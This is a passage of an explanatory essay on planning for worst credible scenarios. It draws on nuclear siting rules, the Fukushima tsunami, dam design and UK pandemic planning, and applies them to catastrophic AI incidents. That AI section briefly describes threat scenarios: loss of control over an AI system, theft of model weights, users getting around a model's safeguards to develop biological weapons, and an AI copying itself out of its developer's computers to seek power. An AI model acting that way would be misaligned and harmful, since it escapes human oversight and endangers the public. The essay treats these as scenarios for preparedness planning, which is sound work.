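# Planning for catastrophic AI incidents around a worst credible scenario

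## What a worst credible scenario is and what planners use it for

Contingency planning means deciding, before an emergency, how people will respond to it. Governments, companies and aid agencies do it for floods, epidemics, wars and power cuts. UNDRR's *Contingency planning*, an entry by the UN's disaster risk office, defines it as studying the risks and then making arrangements in advance, with named institutions, resources and channels of information. The resulting contingency plan sets out who will do what, with which powers and resources, if a given kind of event occurs.

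*Contingency planning and humanitarian action* (Choularton, 2007), a review of how aid agencies plan, describes a small scenario in which 100,000 refugees cross a border and have no drinking water. The agency plans to send water by tanker for two months, drill deep wells in the camps, hire five people and open a field office nearby. Before any refugees arrive, it picks the drilling sites, negotiates a rental contract for the tankers and moves equipment close to the border. The budget is $1 million.

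Almost everything in that plan depends on the figure of 100,000 refugees. If 300,000 came, the tankers, the wells and the million dollars would not be enough. The harm a planner can imagine has no obvious limit, since nearly every emergency has a worse version, with more people, a washed-out road or cholera in the camp. But the budget is limited, and preparation costs money whether or not the refugees come, so someone has to choose how large an emergency to plan for.

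A planning baseline is the scenario, or set of scenarios, that determines how large an emergency a plan must handle. Planners often use a worst credible scenario for this, meaning the most severe version of an event that experts still think plausible enough to plan for. (The British government's official version is called the "reasonable worst-case scenario".) The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, did something close to this in 2002, when it had to decide how much equipment to keep in a new global depot. According to Choularton, planners looked back at recent crises in Kosovo, Mozambique, East Timor and Central America. They then set the stock levels by assuming that the agency would have to simultaneously start one operation from nothing and expand two others. This combination had to be bad enough to be worth preparing for and believable enough to justify the expense, but nobody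 had to believe that it would happen exactly as described.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

The most likely event is usually mild. Most power cuts, for example, are short and local. Choularton records a reasonable argument for planning around such events, which is that staff time is scarce and the plans for likely events are the ones people will use. Many planners instead believe that an agency that plans for the worst and stays flexible can cope with anything. US chemical regulation requires plant owners to consider both kinds of event. Under the EPA's *Criteria for selecting alternative release scenarios*, the owner of a hazardous plant who has analysed a worst-case release must also analyse a more likely one that would still have effects beyond the site.

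A worst credible event is much more severe than a typical one, and it is not a forecast. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) makes this explicit, describing a worst plausible version of each hazard after discounting extreme or implausible versions.

A worst credible scenario excludes events that are merely imaginable, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses a numerical threshold to separate the two. Under its 2023 order on safety risk, staff need not formally consider an effect whose probability is below 1 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. A numerical threshold suits aviation because the field can often calculate how frequently a part will fail. The same order ranks analytical data first, observed data second and human judgement last. Planners who ask how bad a civil war or a new disease could get have to rely mostly on judgement, so "credible" then means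 that a group of experts found the scenario credible.

A legal or official definition of "catastrophic" sets a minimum, unlike a worst credible scenario. In the Australian state of Victoria, the criteria in Emergency Management Victoria's *Using risk to determine scenarios for assessing capability and capacity* include more than 600 deaths or critical injuries, or more than $15 billion in economic losses. Some AI laws use similar minimums to decide what companies must report. Officials can use a minimum to decide which events count as catastrophic, but not to decide how far beyond it a plan should reach. A planner who treats the minimum as the size of the emergency will prepare for the smallest event that meets the definition.

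The worst credible event can also fall short of the minimum. The Victorian assessors thought that a water supply failure with more than "high" impact was not plausible, so their worst credible water failure was not a catastrophe. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), British officials raised the loss of drinking water to their top rating, "catastrophic". The water supply had not suddenly become more dangerous, but further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services than they had expected, so their worst credible scenario became more severe. The Victorian and British ratings don't contradict each other, because the scales and the water systems differ.

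### A hospital and its fuel tank

Suppose a hospital's generators burn 3,000 litres of diesel a day. Its power cuts normally last an hour or two, so one day's fuel would cover nearly all of them. The director asks engineers at the grid company for the longest regional outage they consider plausible. They say four days, and the director uses that as the planning baseline.

Planners then use the four days to work out what the hospital needs. It needs 12,000 litres of diesel, a tank to hold it, enough technicians to run the generators around the clock, and somewhere for them to sleep. It also needs powers: a permit to store that much fuel, a standing rule that lets the duty manager cancel planned operations without waiting for the board, and an agreement with the hospital in the next town to take some patients.

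On the fifth day the power is still off and the hospital's fuel tank is empty. The agreement with the hospital in the next town is of little use, because that hospital is on the same grid and in the same trouble. Nobody has decided which patients should leave first, because a four-day emergency would not have required it. The director could have bought a ten-day tank, but the hospital would then have faced the same problems on the eleventh day.

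The hospital can get past the limit more cheaply by using less fuel. If it runs normally on the first day and then halves its consumption, the remaining 9,000 litres last six more days, so the same tank lasts seven days in all. Gaining those three extra days requires someone to have worked out beforehand which wards can close and who gives the order.

Real American hospitals plan for a similar period. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, asks for a plan covering 96 hours. According to its *Emergency Management* guidance, hospitals need not stockpile supplies for 96 hours or stay fully functional throughout, but they must know their capabilities and limits well enough to decide when to curtail services, stop non-urgent care or transfer patients. An article in the trade magazine Health Facilities Management, also titled *Emergency Management*, lists three options: stay open indefinitely,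 stay open for a set time and then close, or close at once. The 96 hours are therefore mainly a period to think through. Unlike stored fuel alone, having thought about how to close gives a hospital some guidance if the emergency lasts longer than that.

A plan can also set a limit that its resources can't support. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, warns that many contingency plans assume that enough staff and supplies exist or will quickly appear. Such plans give the impression that people can manage a crisis that would far exceed their capacity. The hospital would be making this mistake if it planned for four days with a tank that lasts only two.

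### Where to put the limit, and how much to write down

Planning around a worst credible scenario requires deciding where the upper limit goes, who sets it, and how detailed the plan should be.

Planners often ask experts to set the limit when they have little else to go on. Choularton finds that scenarios by expert consensus are common where there is no good historical record, and where the hazard is a social one, such as conflict, that is hard to model. But deciding whether a scenario is "plausible enough to plan for" involves two questions. If a hospital is planning for a power cut, grid engineers are the right people to ask how long the power could stay off. They have no special standing on how much the hospital should spend on an outage that will probably never happen, which is a decision for whoever is responsible for the money and the patients. The UK government openly combines the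 two questions when it justifies leaving out the extremes. It says this allows for preparations that are "both proportionate and effective", and whether preparations are proportionate is a judgement about cost. An expert panel that gives a single figure may have made that judgement too, without anyone noticing.

A baseline also has to capture the kind of emergency, not only its size. In 2000 a peace process seemed likely to end the civil war in Burundi, and the World Food Programme began to plan for the return of more than half a million refugees. Choularton reports that planners had at least ten different scenarios at one point. They narrowed these to two by asking what the agency would have to do in each. If refugees came back in an organised way, they would pass through transit centres and collect food, seeds and tools. If they walked home on their own, which planners thought more likely,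 the agency would have to distribute food commune by commune across the country. Both scenarios involved the same refugees, but a plan for one would have served the other badly. Planning for the worst therefore covers smaller emergencies of the same kind, but not every smaller emergency.

Plans vary widely in detail. Some of those that Choularton reviewed were checklists, while others listed procurement needs down to the tables and chairs. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), from the US emergency agency FEMA, advises against plans so detailed that people must follow them exactly and against plans too general to give direction. That is sensible but gives little help to someone starting a plan. Its advice to write down common tasks once is more useful. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all force an evacuation, and evacuating people and opening shelters is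 broadly the same work each time.

Detailed plans also go out of date. During the Rwandan crisis of 1994, the population of one camp rose from 10,000 to 50,000 in a week. The charity World Vision made plans for the camp in the middle of that week, but they were obsolete by the time the budgets were approved. Some very specific details are still useful, such as the conditions for releasing money. When UNHCR prepared in 2001 for refugees to enter Kosovo from Macedonia, it linked its plan to a central emergency fund that released money as soon as arrivals reached preset numbers. A condition like this, which sets part of a plan in motion, is called a trigger. UNHCR had arranged its funding in advance, so it didn't have to wait for money as World Vision did. Both cases come from Choularton's review, and they suggest that a plan's length matters less than which decisions it settles beforehand.

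Some agencies, including UNICEF and CARE, update their general preparations every year and write a detailed plan only when early warning points to a particular crisis. This avoids a good deal of wasted effort, provided the warning leaves enough time to write the plan.

There is little evidence that planning helps, given how much of it is done. Choularton found that practitioners overwhelmingly agree that planning improves the response, but that there has been little formal evaluation. Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that a response can fail despite a well-made plan or succeed despite poor planning, since planners can anticipate only some of what shapes a crisis. This is a reason to have modest expectations of any plan, whatever its length.

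### What counts as a catastrophic AI incident

A catastrophic AI incident is an event in which the misuse or failure of an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm on the scale of a major disaster. People might use a model to make a biological weapon or to launch a cyber attack on something like a power grid. They might lose control of an AI system and find it hard or impossible to regain. An AI system that hospitals, banks or ports depend on might also stop working, or start making the same mistake everywhere at once.

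*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three such events for the US government. In one, a company lets an AI system automate much of its research and loses control of it. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. In the third, users get around the safeguards on a public model to develop biological weapons. The scenarios only had to be plausible, which is close to the test for a worst credible scenario. But they served a different purpose, which was to find gaps in the government's ability to detect and respond to a threat. A scenario can expose a gap without settling how large an emergency the government should be ready for.

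Deciding which scenarios are credible is unusually hard with AI, because some researchers do not consider the worst imaginable outcome far-fetched. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI soon, and human extinction as its likely consequence. Anyone who agrees with them cannot rule out extinction as implausible. An emergency plan would be useless after extinction, but it can deal with an earlier stage. Barnett and Scher give the example of an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power.

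Their agenda contains about 400 research questions. One of those they mark as most important asks what emergency response plans AI projects and the US government should have, to limit the immediate harm and to draw the right lessons afterwards. Under this question, they list a review of existing emergency response plans in other fields as work still to be done.

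## Nuclear accidents and tsunamis: expert limits that events exceeded

Nuclear power is a sensible place to begin such a review, because its regulators have been asking experts for a worst credible accident since the 1940s. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, to judge the safety of the reactors that its own laboratories and contractors were proposing. The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst "plausible mishap" and to show that the reactor would prevent it or limit the damage. Engineers usually learn by building things and seeing what breaks. Teller thought that impossible here. According to the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, he said that "the trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic". (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over the AEC's regulatory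 work in 1975.)

### The maximum credible accident

Regulators soon called this accident the "maximum credible accident". The NRC defines it as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other that seems credible during the plant's lifetime.

In the 1950s and 1960s, regulators used the worst credible accident to decide where a reactor could go. According to an early statement of principles in the NRC's records, the aim was for everyone off-site to have a "reasonably good chance of not being seriously hurt" in an unlikely but credible accident. New designs belonged at isolated sites, and the less experience engineers had with a design, the more isolated its site had to be, to make up for not knowing what could go wrong.

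The AEC published a siting rule in 1962 that turned this into arithmetic. The NRC and EPA, in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1978), describe how regulators did the sum. They assume that the reactor loses its coolant, and that all the radioactive noble gases in the core and half the iodine escape into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The containment holds but leaks at a fixed rate. The weather is bad too, so still that doses would be higher no more than 5% of the time. A person who stands at the edge of the plant's own land for the first two hours must then receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The same doses apply at the edge of a wider area with few residents, but there the person stays for the 30 days that the cloud takes to pass. (A rem is a unit of radiation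 dose. Early illness begins at about 50 rem to the whole body.)

An operator whose site failed this test did not have to move. It could add safety equipment until the calculated doses came down, so an accident that regulators had invented for choosing sites also began to shape the plants themselves. They came to call it a design-basis accident, meaning one that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. (They also have a "design-basis threat" for human attackers.)

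Most of these assumptions are pessimistic, and the NRC and EPA thought the release in the standard calculation was much larger than anyone should realistically expect. But the assumption that the containment holds is optimistic. If the containment burst after a meltdown, hundreds of millions of curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive material could escape, compared with thousands if the molten core sank through the floor. Regulators put meltdowns and containment failures in "Class 9", a category for accidents they considered too improbable to require special provisions in a plant's design.

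Much of the result therefore depended on what counted as "credible". Leaving out a burst containment could change the result far more than the choice of weather. That exclusion was a judgement about probability, but unlike the FAA's threshold it had no number, so nobody could check it or argue that the true figure was ten times higher.

The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected in 1967 that regulating by design-basis accidents was arbitrary. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his alternative, which was to study a spectrum of accidents, each with a probability and a consequence. He drew a curve that set the largest acceptable release of radioactive iodine for each level of probability. His method keeps very improbable accidents in the analysis, whereas the older rule excludes any accident that a committee judges even slightly too unlikely.

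The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a large margin of error. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors would have a core melt about once every 200 years.

### Ten miles and fifty miles

In 1976 an association of state radiation officials asked the NRC to name "the most severe accident basis" for emergency plans outside nuclear plants, in effect a worst credible scenario. A task force from the NRC and the EPA worked on the request for two years and declined to name one. In its 1978 planning basis, NUREG-0396, the task force concluded that no single accident would be adequate because accidents differ in kind as well as in size. The possible choices also ranged from no planning, on the grounds that a serious release was unlikely, to planning for the worst accident physically possible.

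The task force then needed another way to limit the work. It considered a probability cut-off, but nobody planned for other emergencies that way, and Americans tolerated far more probable disasters of similar size without any specific plan. A cost-benefit calculation would have required a dollar value for injuries that a plan might prevent. The members instead looked at the consequences of a full range of accidents, including meltdowns, and used probability to keep the range reasonable. They admitted that planning for reactor accidents was "a matter of prudence rather than necessity", because they estimated that severe ones were at least 100 times less likely than the hurricanes and tornadoes states already faced.

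Planners received distances, times and a list of radioactive materials instead of a specific accident. The times had to be loose because a major release might begin anywhere from half an hour to 30 hours after the first failure. The members considered distance the most important of the three, because planners need it to work out who lives in the area, which authorities are responsible and how to reach them.

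To find the distance, the task force needed a radiation dose that would call for action. The EPA had already proposed that officials protect people who would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem to the whole body, or 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. These doses are thresholds for action, and some people could still receive more.

The members began with the design-basis accident. They collected the calculations for 129 reactor units and found that the higher trigger doses did not occur beyond 10 miles at any site. The lower trigger doses occurred beyond 10 miles at about 30% of the units, but only under the siting rule's pessimistic assumptions.

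If a core melted, the chance of doses above the trigger levels was about 70% at 2 miles from the plant, 40% at 5 miles and 30% at 10 miles. Multiplying 30% by the 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a core melt gives each reactor about a 1-in-67,000 chance per year of causing such doses 10 miles away. The task force expected American plants to have accumulated about 500 reactor-years of operation within the next few years. Over those 500 reactor-years, the chance that officials would have to act outside the zone was a little under 1%.

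A 30% chance at the boundary, given a meltdown, looks like a thin safety margin. The better argument for 10 miles concerns the worst releases, in which the containment fails outright. Doses above the trigger levels can then reach very far, but deadly doses mostly do not. In simulations, most early deaths occurred within about 10 miles, and evacuating that area starting within an hour cut early deaths and injuries to roughly zero. Beyond 10 miles, whether people left or took shelter made little difference to those numbers. The 10-mile line therefore marks the area where planning in advance saves the most lives, though people outside it could still be in some danger.

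The 50-mile zone is meant to protect food, especially milk, because cows graze over a wide area and pass the iodine into their milk. For the same concentration of iodine-131 in the air, the thyroid dose from milk can be around 300 times the dose from breathing. The task force expected shifting winds and fallout to confine most of the problem to about 50 miles, but the figure also depended on a regulation that did not exist yet. The guidelines then in force called for action at 10 rem to the thyroid, and 25 miles would have been enough to meet them. The task force chose 50 because it expected health officials to accept less risk and start protecting milk at about 1.5 rem.

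The task force asked for fairly modest plans inside the zones, covering which organisations would respond, how they would warn the public and when they would shelter or evacuate people. It did not want new fallout shelters, stockpiles of animal feed or drills for the general public.

Officials would improvise outside the zones, using the same reasoning as inside them. The task force thought it inappropriate to write specific plans for the most severe accidents, but wanted planners to consider whether plans for smaller accidents could be expanded to cope with them. The NRC later justified the 10-mile radius partly by arguing that detailed planning within it would provide a "substantial base for expansion".

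The argument is plausible for some parts of a plan and doubtful for others. A chain of command and a method of estimating doses work at 20 miles much as they do at 10. But doubling the radius quadruples the area, so if people live evenly across it, four times as many of them could need buses and hospital beds. The task force was counting on state and federal agencies to make up the difference, as they do in other disasters.

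In March 1979, three months after the task force published its work, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, but the containment held. The zones have outlasted the belief that a meltdown was too improbable to design for. Federal rules still refer planners to the 1978 document, according to a copy last checked in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations.

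### Fukushima and the 3.1-metre wave

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached a port in the same prefecture after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to the site and sent a tsunami of around 15 metres into the plant. The flood knocked out most of the backup supply, and three reactors lost their cooling and melted down.

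According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 report on the accident, the designers had no records of tsunamis from the stretch of the Japan Trench directly offshore, and they took this as support for the figure of 3.1 metres. Japanese scientists expected earthquakes of about magnitude 8 from the trench and did not consider magnitude 9 credible. Yet earthquakes that large had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings around the Pacific, shortly before the first reactor received its construction licence.

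In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights, based on the assumption that no tsunami would start in the trench directly off Fukushima. Using this method with newer data on the seabed and tides, TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, revised its estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009. It raised the motors of some cooling pumps but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency diesel generators.

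By then the company also had a much higher estimate. Between 2007 and 2009 it had tried a government earthquake research body's model, which did not rely only on the historical record. For an assumed magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, the model gave a wave of around 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator decided the question needed more study, and the electricity companies asked the civil engineers to review the models. The review was still going on when the tsunami arrived. TEPCO had taken no interim precautions, and the regulator had not told it to take any.

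The estimate of a 15-metre wave did not require assuming a magnitude 9 earthquake. Scientists underestimated the largest credible earthquake, but one close to the size they already expected, in a place where they had no record of one, would have been enough to flood the plant. Continuing to rely on the lower wave estimate while experts debated the higher one was a more avoidable mistake, because some precautions did not depend on which estimate was right. The IAEA pointed out that key safety equipment was neither in watertight compartments nor on higher ground. Either measure would probably have helped against a wave of 8 metres as well as one of 15. Floods at the Le Blayais plant in France in 1999 and the Madras plant in India in 2004 were also warnings.

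TEPCO's guidelines for severe accidents did not cover several reactors losing power and cooling together, and the operators had never practised for it. They used batteries from cars to open pressure valves and pumped in seawater with fire engines. At the first reactor, they took more than 14 hours to release the pressure in the containment. They had just connected a seawater line and a power supply to the reactor when an explosion damaged both.

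Outside the plant, Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, with nothing to coordinate them. The emergency centre was only 5 km from the reactors, and radiation forced the staff to leave within days. Officials had expected a computer model that forecast radiation doses to help them decide on evacuations, but because the plant had lost power, they had no estimate of the release to put into it. They based their decisions on the condition of the reactors instead, and in about a day they widened the evacuation zone from 2 km to 3, then 10, then 20.

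The response grew well beyond its first limits, but it only partly supports the American argument about expansion. The authorities issued the orders quickly but found them much harder to carry out, especially for patients in hospitals and nursing homes inside the 20 km zone. They handed out iodine tablets unevenly, mainly because they lacked detailed arrangements, and they had no criteria for moving people away for longer periods. The IAEA later advised settling the first protective actions in advance, tying them to plant conditions that operators can recognise, and arranging beforehand for officials to extend them.

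### Two tsunamis instead of one

Japan's Cabinet Office, in its *Report of the Committee for Technical Investigation on Countermeasures for Earthquakes* (2011), told planners to prepare for two sizes of tsunami. The smaller comes once every several decades to a century or so, and planners use it to decide how high to build sea walls. The other is the largest tsunami possible. Planners assume that it will come over the walls, and they use it to choose evacuation routes and places of refuge.

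The limits differ because walls and evacuations have different costs and fail in different ways. Every extra metre of wall costs money along the whole coast to guard against a wave that may not come for a thousand years, and a wall protects people far less once the sea pours over it. Evacuation is cheaper to extend. Where there is a hill, a path to 30 metres costs little more than one to 15, and it also works for smaller waves. But evacuation doesn't protect homes, ports and factories, so walls are still worth building against frequent tsunamis.

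The "largest possible" tsunami is still an expert judgement. Officials now try to consider every possibility when they estimate damage, according to Japan's 2026 *White Paper on Disaster Management*. For the trenches off northern Japan, however, they inferred the largest tsunami from deposits that tsunamis left on land over the past 6,000 years. This record is far longer than the one the designers of Fukushima Daiichi used, but it does not rule out a bigger wave.

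The largest of these official estimates concerns the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast, which has produced a great earthquake every 100 to 200 years. In 2012 the government estimated that one could kill up to 323,000 people, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Nankai Trough Megaquake Working Group's Report* gives the 2025 estimate as up to 298,000 deaths, for an earthquake late on a winter night. RTHK's *Tokyo updates toll for next potential 'megaquake'* (2025) attributes 215,000 of those deaths to the tsunami, 73,000 to collapsing buildings and 9,000 to fire.

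That is a small improvement for more than a decade of work, in which the share of coastal levees that were complete rose from 39% to 65%. According to the Cabinet Office's explanatory material for the working group's report, the government aimed in 2014 to cut deaths by about 80% from a baseline of roughly 332,000. That would have left about 66,000. The old and new totals are not fully comparable, though, because officials also reviewed the tsunami heights, the expected shaking and the methods of calculation.

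The toll also depends heavily on how quickly people leave. Miyazaki Prefecture, in its *Outline of Revised Damage Estimates for a Nankai Trough Megaquake* (2026), expects about 21,000 deaths within its borders if 20% of people evacuate early, and about 5,400 if 70% do. The national government expects about 39,000 deaths in the prefecture at the same 20%. These official estimates of the worst case differ by almost a factor of two, but Miyazaki can teach people to leave at once without resolving the difference.

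### The most rain that can fall

If a dam's failure would kill people downstream, American engineers often size its spillway, the channel that lets excess water escape, for the "probable maximum precipitation". This traditionally meant the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. To estimate it, meteorologists take the largest storms on record and calculate how much rain each would have dropped if the air had held as much moisture as it plausibly could. They then calculate how much rain those storms would drop on the river basin above the dam, and use the largest result as the design figure.

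The method does not establish a true maximum, because it starts from recorded storms and a warmer atmosphere can hold more water. In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies proposed defining the probable maximum as a depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any one year, in a stated climate, instead of as a physical upper bound. A dam owner would then know that some risk remained, and engineers could recalculate the figure as the climate changed. The committee looked to detailed climate models for the extreme storms missing from the historical record.

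Fixed limits are still defensible. A spillway has to have a definite size, and engineers using the Academies' definition would still need a single figure for each dam. An inspector can check whether a spillway carries a given flow, but it is much harder to check that the flow has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year, because nobody has a million years of records. The 1978 task force had this problem with reactors. The Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were so uncertain that the task force could not confidently say whether the design-basis accident or one of the less severe meltdowns was more likely.

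A fixed limit can also work if engineers leave enough margin above it. The shaking at five of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors in 2011 was significantly stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. Japanese engineers had cautiously built in large margins for earthquakes, but no comparable margin for flooding.

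## The British reasonable worst-case scenario, from influenza to COVID-19

The tsunami at Fukushima was about five times as high as the one the plant's designers had planned for. British pandemic planners, by contrast, were preparing before 2020 for an influenza pandemic that could kill 750,000 people in the UK, more than three times as many as COVID-19 had killed there by the end of 2023. But much of their plan was of little use against a coronavirus.

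### How officials write a scenario

In its classified National Security Risk Assessment, the British government assesses the worst emergencies it might face. It also publishes a version, the National Risk Register, for businesses, councils and charities. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries, which include river floods, power cuts and an attack on a NATO ally. Each entry is based on a reasonable worst-case scenario.

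A department or other public body owns each risk and is responsible for its scenario. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 edition, the owner consults experts, discounts highly unlikely versions of the event and describes the worst one that remains. It then estimates how likely that version is and how much harm it would do. Groups of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government check the result for gaps, uncertain claims and inconsistent scores.

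The outside experts therefore mostly challenge a limit that officials have already drafted. This leaves the judgement about cost with people who answer to ministers, which is reasonable. But the department that drafts the scenario usually has to prepare for it too, and a more severe scenario means more work and more spending, so there is good reason to let outsiders check the draft.

To score likelihood, officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. They use two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster, and weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. The scale runs from 1 to 5:

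| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

The top band starts at only 25% because all of these events are fairly unlikely. The bottom band has no lower limit, although in editions from the early 2010s it ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 over five years. Officials now discount "highly unlikely" versions of an event, but the published method doesn't give a probability for that phrase. Two British departments could therefore reasonably choose different cut-offs, whereas American aviation officials can look theirs up.

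Officials score harm under seven headings: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. They combine the seven scores into one impact score, also from 1 to 5. Both scales are logarithmic, so a risk that scores 3 for likelihood is roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2. Officials also rate their confidence in each score. The register's chart shows each risk as a dot, with lines around it to mark the uncertainty.

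The Cabinet Office intends the register to be a representative set of emergencies rather than a complete list. Planners can use it to work out the "common consequences", meaning the effects that many different events share. For example, a river flood and a cyber attack could both cut off electricity and telecommunications. In the worst case for river flooding, a two-week flood in a large urban area cuts them off for several weeks.

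Like FEMA's advice to write down common tasks once, this avoids duplicated effort, but it also directs attention to what happens after the harm has begun. That is mostly fine for a flood, because nobody can stop the rain. In an epidemic, the number of people who need a hospital bed next month depends on what the authorities do this month, so a plan that takes that number as given leaves out the most important decision.

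### Half the population ill

The influenza strategy that the UK government published in 2011 was still in force when COVID-19 arrived. Its worst case assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. In a population of 60 million, that means 30 million people ill and 750,000 dead. The 2017 edition of the register gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, with the same upper figure.

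A virus is less likely to be both extremely infectious and extremely deadly than to be only one of the two. The strategy therefore asked local planners to prepare for a lower toll of 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks, with perhaps half of them in the worst three. At the upper figure, that is more than 50,000 extra deaths a week during those three weeks, in a country where about 11,000 people die in an ordinary week. In a worse pandemic, local services would need national help.

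A council can use these numbers to work out how much mortuary space it needs, and a hospital can use them to estimate how many nurses will be off sick at once. But they don't help anyone decide whether to close schools or how to find the people an infected passenger sat next to. According to the strategy, trying to halt a new influenza virus would fail and waste resources. This view had some basis, because influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves very little time to trace contacts. The strategy relied instead on treating the sick with antiviral drugs from a government stockpile until a vaccine was ready.

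Officials still use the 50% figure in the register's current pandemic scenario, in which an unknown pathogen, "disease X", makes up to half the population ill. The UK government puts the scenario's likelihood at 5% to 25% over five years, or between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 18 in any one year. That is high for a scenario at the edge of what experts find credible, and it suggests that a somewhat worse pandemic is also plausible. The government notes that the share who fall ill could be higher or lower.

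### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

British officials had already used a worst-case figure during a real pandemic. Swine flu, a new strain of H1N1 influenza, reached the UK in the spring of 2009. In July the government's planning assumptions were that up to 30% of the population would fall ill and up to 0.35% of those people would die. In a country of about 61 million, that meant roughly 65,000 deaths, a figure that made newspaper headlines. An official review by Deirdre Hine the following year counted 457 deaths.

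The planning figure was about 140 times too high as a forecast, but a worst credible scenario is too mild if events regularly match it. The fatality ratio was so uncertain in July because, in the first weeks of an outbreak, doctors mostly see people who are ill enough to seek help. People with mild cases stay at home and are not counted, though including them would lower the ratio.

Officials lowered the figure as they learned more, to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Planners can't do this before an emergency, because they have no patients to learn from. Once one starts, though, they should quickly stop relying on the original number, and a plan is better if people can scale it down as well as up.

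The mistake about the emergency's size was also fairly harmless because planners had expected this kind of emergency. Swine flu was influenza, so the antiviral drugs worked, and manufacturers already knew how to make a vaccine. Vaccination began that October.

### The wrong disease

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's official COVID-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country was "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency", let alone the pandemic that came. In 2019 many people, in the UK and abroad, had described it as one of the best prepared countries in the world. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, had legal powers to obtain documents and testimony. Her team disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the people and organisations taking part, and called 68 witnesses. The report is therefore strong evidence of what officials had planned and overlooked,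 but weaker evidence of how many lives a better plan would have saved, which nobody can observe.

Hallett found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied on a single scenario, influenza, and built their only pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, on it. They had planned to cope with the illness and deaths a virus would cause, and given too little thought to preventing its spread. When COVID-19 arrived, the government more or less abandoned the strategy.

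Mistakes about the size of an event need different remedies from mistakes about its kind. The influenza scenario was large enough. By the end of 2023, about 230,000 British death certificates had mentioned COVID-19, which is within the range that local planners were supposed to be able to handle. Lockdowns and vaccines held that number down. But in March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London published the best-known estimate of deaths without any measures, and even that was 510,000 for Great Britain, well below the scenario's 750,000.

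The register also had an entry for new infectious diseases, and here officials did greatly underestimate the size of the threat. The 2017 edition described several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. This made sense for diseases like SARS and Ebola, which had caused frightening outbreaks without infecting a large part of any rich country. Planners therefore had one scenario for a huge influenza pandemic and another for a small outbreak of a new disease, but neither covered a new disease on the scale of the influenza pandemic, which is what COVID-19 was.

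Doubling the influenza scenario to 1.5 million deaths would have made the plan more expensive without making it much better. Officials would have planned for more mortuaries, more antiviral drugs and more sick nurses. They would still have had no way to test hundreds of thousands of people a day, trace their contacts and support them while they isolated. Hallett singled out the lack of a scalable test-and-trace system. The drugs in the stockpile did not work against the new virus, and no vaccine existed for any human coronavirus.

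The government's main decision was also one that the scenario had never led anyone to prepare for. On 23 March 2020 it ordered people to stay at home, a step that Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable". Officials had to work out in the middle of the emergency which businesses would close, how people would be paid and what would happen to schoolchildren. They could have studied those questions beforehand without knowing which virus would raise them. (They might still have decided against a lockdown. Studying a measure in advance is also a way to discover that its costs are too high.)

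Planners didn't need hindsight to prepare for a disease like COVID-19. They can't prepare for each of an unlimited number of possible diseases, but they can prepare for the ways diseases spread and the ways to interrupt them, which are far fewer. Coronaviruses were also a known threat. SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, another coronavirus, caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015. South Korea then expanded its capacity for testing and tracing, and used it in 2020. British officials had the same warning, much as TEPCO knew about the floods at Le Blayais and Madras.

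Hallett also criticised the paperwork. There was a great deal of it, the guidance was not flexible enough, and the policy documents were out of date, bureaucratic and full of jargon. A two-page plan that assumed influenza and treated its spread as unstoppable would also have failed, though ministers would have noticed the assumption sooner. In a long document, an assumption on page 15 can determine everything that follows, but readers looking for their own department's tasks will probably skip it.

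### What the government kept

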